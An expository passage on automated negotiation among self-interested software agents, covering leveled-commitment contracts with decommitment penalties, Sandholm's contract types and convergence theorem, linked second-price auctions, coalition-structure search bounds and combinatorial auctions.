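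Low but nonzero penalties gave the best results in every setting, better than binding contracts or contracts that agents could leave for free. The size of the penalty mattered less when agents looked ahead. Among agents that did not look ahead, self-interested ones reached a higher social welfare sooner than cooperative ones when penalties were low. This may be because a short-sighted cooperative agent refuses any step that lowers social welfare, so it gets stuck in a local optimum. A self-interested agent takes such a step if it gains from it, which may open the way to better contracts.

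Agents that can back out of contracts can also get stuck in an endless loop of signing and leaving the same contract. A protocol can cancel the original offer when an agent leaves, but it cannot easily stop the same two agents from writing an identical contract. Penalties that rise with time can break the loop. But if the clock restarts with each contract, every new copy begins with a low penalty and the loop can continue. Andersson and Sandholm found that penalties must depend at least partly on absolute time, so that later contracts start with higher ones.

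### Shared odds, independent offers and enforcement

In the basic model, both agents know the true odds of each other's outside offers. Competing freight companies would rarely know this much. When both agents' futures are uncertain, one agent's mistaken beliefs can also hurt the other, because they affect when the mistaken agent leaves the contract. When only one future is uncertain, a mistaken agent can hurt only itself. In Sandholm and Lesser's example, a contractee turns down a guaranteed 55 for a contract that pays 60, or a penalty of 10 if the contractor leaves, in which case the contractee has no other work. It believes that the contractor's outside offer, v, lies between 50 and 150, so it expects the contractor always to stay. But v actually lies between 0 and 100, so the contractor leaves half the time and the contractee's expected payoff is only 35.

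It also matters that the two offers are independent. A fuel shortage, for example, could raise both by raising haulage prices for everyone. In the extreme case where v and w always rise and fall by the same amount, the difference between them is fixed, so ending the contract is either always or never worthwhile for the pair. A right to leave then adds nothing to the choice between a binding contract and no contract.

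The theorems also assume that an agent who leaves always pays the other party the penalty, which requires a court, a deposit or a trusted payment system. Economists and lawyers had long studied what someone who breaks a contract should pay. Sandholm and Lesser cite Posner's *Economic Analysis of Law*, among others, but point out that this work usually assesses the payment after the breach, and that penalty clauses usually aim to make people keep their promises. In leveled commitment, both sides agree beforehand on the price of leaving and expect that one of them may leave. The penalty in their efficiency proof is still close to an ordinary legal remedy, expectation damages, because it equals the contractee's expected loss, which those damages are meant to cover.

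Bidders in American auctions of radio spectrum had a related right. They could withdraw a winning bid, but if the item then sold for less, they had to pay the difference. The seller lost nothing, but bidders did not know the cost of withdrawing when they decided to do so. A penalty agreed in advance removes that uncertainty, although it may not cover the other party's loss.

### Penalties set by negotiation

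By 2001, Mitsubishi had applied leveled commitment to an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan, and other groups had used it for manufacturing and for a digital library. In applications like these, the system's designer usually set the penalty as a fixed sum or a share of the price. In *Negotiation Over Decommitment Penalty* (An and Lesser, 2011), the agents bargain over the penalty and the price together.

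An and Lesser simulated markets with 2 to 20 contractors and 2 to 20 contractees. Doing a task cost a contractor between 50 and 100 and a contractee between 0 and 50. In each round, one contractor met one contractee and proposed a price, which the contractee could accept or reject. They ran 100 random cases for each setting and divided the agents' total cost by the lowest possible total, so the best possible ratio was 1.

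| How the penalty was set | Agents that do not look ahead | Agents that look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed by the contractor | 2.161 | 3.109 |
| Fixed at 20 | 2.529 | 3.573 |
| 30% of the price | 2.541 | 3.547 |
| Fixed at 40 | 2.653 | 3.627 |
| No penalty | 3.837 | 3.844 |

With no penalty, agents left four times as many contracts as with a penalty of 10. This fits Andersson and Sandholm's finding that penalties should be low but above zero. Agents that looked ahead did worse because they held out for better offers and signed fewer contracts.

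The best result owes less to bargaining than the paper's title suggests. The contractee could not make a counteroffer, and contractors that did not look ahead set their penalties with An and Lesser's formula, which gave cheap contracts high penalties. The experiment therefore shows the value of fitting the penalty to the contract, which Sandholm and Lesser had also recommended. Even the best method left costs at more than twice the minimum. An and Lesser found that with only two agents, the total payoff came close to the maximum even when the agent making the offer chose the price and penalty only to benefit itself.

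## The 1999 textbook chapter and its theorems on task trading

In "Distributed Rational Decision Making", chapter 5 of the textbook edited by Weiss, Sandholm considered which kinds of contract agents need to reach a good allocation, and when another protocol might serve them better. He compared voting, auctions, bargaining, markets, contracting and coalitions by social welfare, individual rationality and the other criteria introduced earlier. Much of the chapter summarises standard theory, such as Arrow's impossibility theorem for voting, Nash's and Rubinstein's solutions to bargaining, and the Shapley value for dividing a coalition's gains.

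Sandholm argues that limits on computation change which protocols work. One of his examples is the revelation principle. If agents reach some outcome in equilibrium by lying, a designer can get the same outcome with a protocol that takes truthful reports and computes each agent's best lie for it. In theory, designers therefore need to consider only truthful protocols, but this calculation may be too hard for the protocol in practice, and someone has to supply the computing power.

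### Four kinds of contract

Sandholm uses a small delivery problem with two agents and two tasks, t1 and t2. The costs are:

| | t1 only | t2 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Agent 1 can do t2 at no extra cost if it is already doing t1, so the best allocation gives it both tasks, at a total cost of 2.

Suppose agent 2 starts with both tasks. Transferring t1 would cut agent 2's costs by 1 but raise agent 1's by 2. Transferring t2 would cut agent 2's costs by 1 and raise agent 1's by the same amount, leaving no gain to share. No single transfer is individually rational, so the allocation is a local optimum. Transferring both tasks together cuts agent 2's costs by 2.5 and raises agent 1's by 2, which leaves a gain of 0.5 to share.

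Most versions of the contract net allowed only one task per contract. Sandholm calls this an original, or O, contract, and adds three other types. Each can improve some allocations that the other three cannot (Theorem 5.15), as in these cases:

| Type | What changes hands | A case that only this type can improve |
|---|---|---|
| Original (O) | One task, for a payment | A firm's only delivery would be cheaper for a firm that has none |
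| Cluster (C) | Several tasks together, for a payment | Agent 2 has both t1 and t2 |
| Swap (S) | One task from each of two agents | Two full lorries each carry a parcel that suits the other firm better |
| Multiagent (M) | Tasks among three or more agents at once | Three full lorries each carry a parcel that suits the next firm in a ring, and that the third firm cannot handle |

Even all four types together may not be enough (Theorem 5.16). Suppose two small parcels fill firm A's lorry, one large parcel fills firm B's, and both firms would save money by exchanging loads. A one-way transfer would overload a lorry, and so would swapping one small parcel for the large one. The firms need to exchange two parcels for one, which combines a cluster with a swap.

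### The contract that always reaches the best allocation

An OCSM contract combines the four types. It specifies which tasks each agent gives to each other agent and how much it pays them. A single OCSM contract can therefore turn any allocation into any other.

Theorem 5.17 states that if the protocol allows OCSM contracts, and the numbers of agents and tasks are finite, any sequence of individually rational contracts reaches the best allocation in a finite number of steps. The proof is short:

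1. If the current allocation is not the best, one OCSM contract leads directly to the best. It lowers total cost, and the payments can divide the gain so that every party benefits. The agents therefore cannot run out of individually rational contracts before they reach the best allocation.
2. Every individually rational contract lowers total cost, so the agents never return to an earlier allocation. There are only finitely many allocations, so the sequence must end.

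The order of the contracts does not matter. Agents can accept any contract that benefits them without blocking a better allocation later, and they never need to accept a temporary loss.

Sandholm adds that a protocol that forbids even one OCSM contract will fail in some cases. This claim is slightly too strong. Suppose the forbidden contract combines a swap between firms A and B with an unrelated swap between firms C and D. If the combined result is the best allocation, neither swap can raise total cost, so the firms can make each useful swap separately. The claim holds for contracts that do not split into independent parts.

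### What the guarantee costs

The proof shows only that agents never repeat an allocation, which puts no useful limit on the number of steps because even a small problem can have trillions of allocations. Finding a good contract is also hard. Leaving payments aside, there is one OCSM contract from the current allocation to each of the others, and every party has to work out the cost of a new set of tasks to evaluate just one. In *Task Allocation Search*, Vidal tells students that the best allocation is always one step away, but that the difficulty is knowing which step.

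According to Sandholm's chapter in Weiss, TRACONET did not reach even a local optimum on a large real routing problem after several hours on five machines, although it used only O contracts. For problems of this size, he considered it more important that agents can stop at any time and keep their gains so far. The workshop report *Market-Oriented Approaches to Multiagent Systems* makes the same argument for contracting over markets that trade only once prices have settled, because prices in a large market may take too long to settle.

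Restricting agents to simpler contracts can lengthen the process. *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation*, a 2005 paper, gives examples in which the number of small deals needed to reach a result grows exponentially with the number of resources, even though one larger deal would achieve the same result.

The theorem also assumes that agents accept any contract from which they gain, but an agent may get a higher payoff by waiting. Suppose a third agent could do both t1 and t2 at a cost of 1, and that agents always agree on a price halfway between their marginal costs. If agent 2 hands both tasks to agent 1 for 2.25, it gains 0.25. Agent 1 can then pass them to agent 3 for 1.5 and keep 0.75. If agent 2 instead refuses and deals with agent 3 directly, it pays 1.75 and gains 0.75. Agent 3 ends up with the tasks in both cases, so waiting raises agent 2's payoff without changing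 social welfare. If agent 3 never makes an offer, however, agent 2 loses the 0.25 it would have gained and keeps the tasks.

Sandholm defends accepting every profitable contract as a practical rule, because an agent needs to evaluate only the contract being offered, while in a full strategic analysis it would have to consider exponentially many possible futures. Agents may also lie about their tasks. In a more restricted setting with two agents, Rosenschein and Zlotkin had found that an agent could sometimes profit by hiding a task or inventing one.

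### Experiments with contract types

In 1998 Andersson and Sandholm compared the contract types on a version of the travelling salesman problem in which several salesmen share out the stops. They varied the number of agents and tasks and let the agents trade until no permitted contract would help. They then compared the social welfare reached and the number of contracts the agents tried and made.

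Among the four simple types, O contracts gave the highest social welfare when there were many agents for each task, and C contracts did when there were few. One likely reason is that few agents have two tasks to bundle when tasks are scarce. O contracts also led to the most completed contracts.

They next tested sequences that mixed the types. These came significantly closer to the best allocation, and sooner, than sequences of a single type. The best alternated between O and C contracts. Swaps and multiagent contracts quickly led to poor local optima. Swaps never change how many tasks each agent has, so if agents 1 and 2 start with one task each, no number of swaps will give agent 1 both. The number of contracts of a given type did not always fall over time, because one contract could make another worthwhile.

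These results support a simple rule for large problems. TRACONET's refined announcers, which could offer either one delivery or a cluster, already came close to following it. But the agents in the experiments searched almost all the possible contracts, which would be far too slow for hundreds of deliveries.

Later researchers used more selective methods on similar problems. In *A Market-based Solution to the Multiple Traveling Salesmen Problem*, Kivelevitch, Cohen and Kumar (2013) had agents trade stops in a market and obtained nearly optimal results in cases small enough to check every allocation. De Jonge and Sierra (2015) used heuristic search to find deals among several agents. In tests on the Negotiating Salesmen Problem, their algorithm significantly reduced the agents' costs and still performed well as the problem became more complex. Neither method restores the guarantee of Theorem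 5.17, but both address Vidal's question of which step to take.

### Second-price auctions and linked tasks

An auctioneer could also hand out the tasks. In a second-price, or Vickrey, auction, the lowest bidder wins the task but is paid the second-lowest bid, so bidding the true cost is best whatever the others do. For example, a centre that can do a job for 12 can bid 12 and receive 25 if its nearest rival bids its own cost of 25. A higher bid would not increase the payment and could lose the centre the job, while a bid below 12 could win the job at a loss.

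Many designers of multiagent systems had adopted second-price auctions for this reason. Sandholm pointed out that the argument fails when linked tasks are auctioned one at a time. Suppose an auctioneer offers t1 and then t2 to the two agents in his example, and each agent knows the other's costs. If they treat the auctions separately, agent 2 wins t1 with a bid of 1.5 against 2, and agent 1 wins t2 with a bid of 1 against 1.5. The total cost is 2.5 instead of 2. If agent 2 considers that it already has t1 when it bids for t2, it also bids 1. The second auction is then a tie, and the total cost is 2.5 whoever wins.

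To work out its best bid for t1, agent 1 has to start with the second auction:

- If agent 1 has t1, it can do t2 at no extra cost and bids 0. Agent 2 bids 1.5, so agent 1 wins and gains 1.5.
- If agent 2 has t1, both agents bid 1. The winner receives 1, which only covers its cost, so neither gains.

Winning t1 is therefore worth an extra 1.5 to agent 1. Carrying out t1 costs the agent 2, so it benefits from winning at any price above 0.5 and should bid 0.5. Agent 2 has nothing extra to gain from t1 and bids 1.5. Agent 1 wins and receives 1.5, which is 0.5 less than its cost, but it makes 1.5 on t2, so its total profit is 1. The agents reach the best allocation only because agent 1 bids a quarter of its true cost for t1.

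Contracts could repair the result of the separate auctions. If agent 2 has t1 and agent 1 has t2, moving t1 to agent 1 lowers agent 2's cost by 1.5 and raises agent 1's by only 1, so an O contract is enough. If the tie left agent 2 with both tasks, the agents would need a cluster contract.

In a real market, an agent would have to predict which tasks will come up later and who will win them. Even if the agent knows everyone's costs, the number of possible futures soon becomes too large to search. Sandholm mentions two remedies. Bidders could bid on groups of tasks, or a winner that fails to get the matching tasks could pay a penalty to leave its contract.

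Computation can undermine the second-price auction even for a single item. Sandholm considers a buyer whose value for an item is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and who can learn the exact value at cost c. A rival is known to value the item at r, less than 0.5.

- Without the information, the buyer bids its average value, 0.5. It wins at price r and gains 0.5 − r on average.
- With the information, the buyer wins only if the item is worth more than r to it. It gains (1 − r)²/2 − c on average.

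The difference is r²/2 − c, so the information is worth buying only if it costs less than r²/2. The buyer should pay up to 0.08 if the rival's value is 0.4, but only up to 0.005 if it is 0.1. The rival's value therefore affects how much effort the buyer should put into calculating its best bid, even though the best bid itself still does not depend on the rival. A freight agent faces the same choice when it decides whether to solve a difficult routing problem before bidding.

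Other limits have less to do with computation. If a winner can pass a task on to someone else, the winner's cost depends partly on what others would charge, so bidding its true cost is no longer generally the best strategy. An auctioneer can lie about the second-lowest bid unless bidders sign their bids electronically. A firm's subcontractors can also learn from its truthful low bid how much profit it is making, and they may demand more.

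Second-price auctions can help bidders collude. In one example, one bidder values an item at 20 and the rest value it at 18. They agree that the first will bid 20 and the others 5, so the first pays only 5. None of the others can profit by breaking the agreement, because to win they would have to bid more than the item is worth to them.

### How many coalitions to check

Firms can form coalitions that pool their deliveries and vehicles instead of trading tasks one at a time. A single coalition of all the firms is not always best, because a larger group has a harder routing problem and needs more communication. The agents must therefore choose how to divide themselves into groups. Ten agents can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and Sandholm thought that trying every grouping was practical only for about 15 agents or fewer.

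Sandholm and his colleagues proved that n agents can guarantee at least 1/n of the best total value by checking 2^(n−1) groupings: the one that keeps all the agents together and every one that splits them into two groups. For ten agents, that means checking 512 groupings, about 0.4% of all those possible.

The guarantee holds if no coalition has a negative value. The best grouping contains at most n coalitions, so at least one of them must provide 1/n or more of the grouping's total value. The search includes every possible coalition, either as the full set of agents or as one side of a split into two, so it must find a grouping worth at least as much as that coalition.

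A search of fewer than 2^(n−1) groupings can't guarantee that its result is within any bound of the best. Each of the n agents can belong to 2^(n−1) different coalitions, but any one grouping contains only one of them. A smaller search therefore misses at least one coalition, which might be worth more than everything else combined. As far as Sandholm knew, all earlier algorithms for the general problem searched fewer groupings than this, so their results could be arbitrarily far from the best.

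Checking one more grouping, in which every agent works alone, raises the guarantee for ten agents from a tenth to a fifth of the best value. After that, the guarantee improves more slowly. Sandholm's algorithm next checks groupings with many small coalitions, because each stage then has fewer groupings to check than it would with three or four coalitions.

In freight, searching the 512 groupings of ten agents means solving 1,023 routing problems, one for each possible coalition. With 30 agents, the search would have to cover about 537 million groupings to guarantee a thirtieth of the best value. The theorem also assumes that a coalition's value does not depend on what outsiders do, which may not hold for firms that compete for the same roads or customers.

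Agents could share the search, but each would prefer to look for groupings that benefit itself. Sandholm suggests assigning each agent a part of the search, then picking an agent at random to repeat another's work. If it finds a better grouping than the other agent reported, the other agent pays it a penalty. A high enough penalty makes honest searching very likely even when checks are rare.

### Bidding on combinations

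Sandholm soon built a system that used the first remedy for linked auctions, letting bidders name a price for a combination of items. *eMediator* (Sandholm, 1999) describes an electronic commerce server with an auction house, a tool for calculating leveled commitment contracts, and a planner that splits an exchange into small deliveries so that neither party can gain much by cheating. To his knowledge, the auction house was the first on the Internet to support such combinatorial auctions.

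With this option, agent 1 in the two-task example can bid 2 for both tasks. Agent 2 bids 2.5, and splitting the tasks between the two agents would cost at least 2.5, so agent 1 wins both. Neither agent has to guess what will happen in a later auction.

The auctioneer can also make truthful bidding the best strategy by using the Groves-Clarke mechanism, which pays each winner according to the difference its presence makes to the others. Without agent 1, the tasks would cost 2.5. When agent 1 takes part, agent 2 has nothing to do, so agent 1 receives 2.5 and gains 0.5, which equals the saving it brings. Its bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives.

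A buyer sometimes needs the auctioneer to accept only one of its bids. Suppose it offers 5 for one item, 4 for another and 7 for both. If the auctioneer can accept any number of these bids, it can sell the items separately and charge 9 instead of 7. Sandholm's server therefore offered XOR bids, of which the auctioneer can accept only one. An airline could use them to bid for several landing slots when it needs only one.

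The difficult calculation moves from the bidders to the auctioneer, who has to choose the most valuable set of bids without selling any item twice. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. It closely resembles the coalition problem, in which no agent may belong to two groups. According to Sandholm, the US Federal Communications Commission saw the appeal of combined bids for its radio spectrum auctions but did not allow them because choosing the winners seemed intractable.

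A hundred items have 2^100 − 1 combinations, but bidders bid on few of them, so Sandholm's algorithm searches only the allocations that the submitted bids can produce. It can still take exponential time in the worst case, though he reported that it scaled very well in practice. To calculate Groves-Clarke payments, the auctioneer must solve the problem once with all the bids and again for each winner, leaving out that winner's bids. Approximate solutions may not be enough, because they can remove bidders' reason to bid truthfully.

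When the server matched buyers with sellers, it set the price halfway between their bids, as TRACONET had done, which still rewards misreporting.

A combinatorial auction also needs a central auctioneer to collect the bids and decide the whole allocation. *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation* treats this as the main difference from contracting, since the auctioneer computes the allocation before anyone receives anything, while contracting agents improve an existing allocation deal by deal. When a day's deliveries are known in advance, the auction avoids the local optima that trap O and C contracts, provided the auctioneer can find the best set of bids. When orders arrive while the lorries are on the road, the auctioneer must collect new bids and solve the problem again, whereas two firms can still exchange a single stop by themselves.
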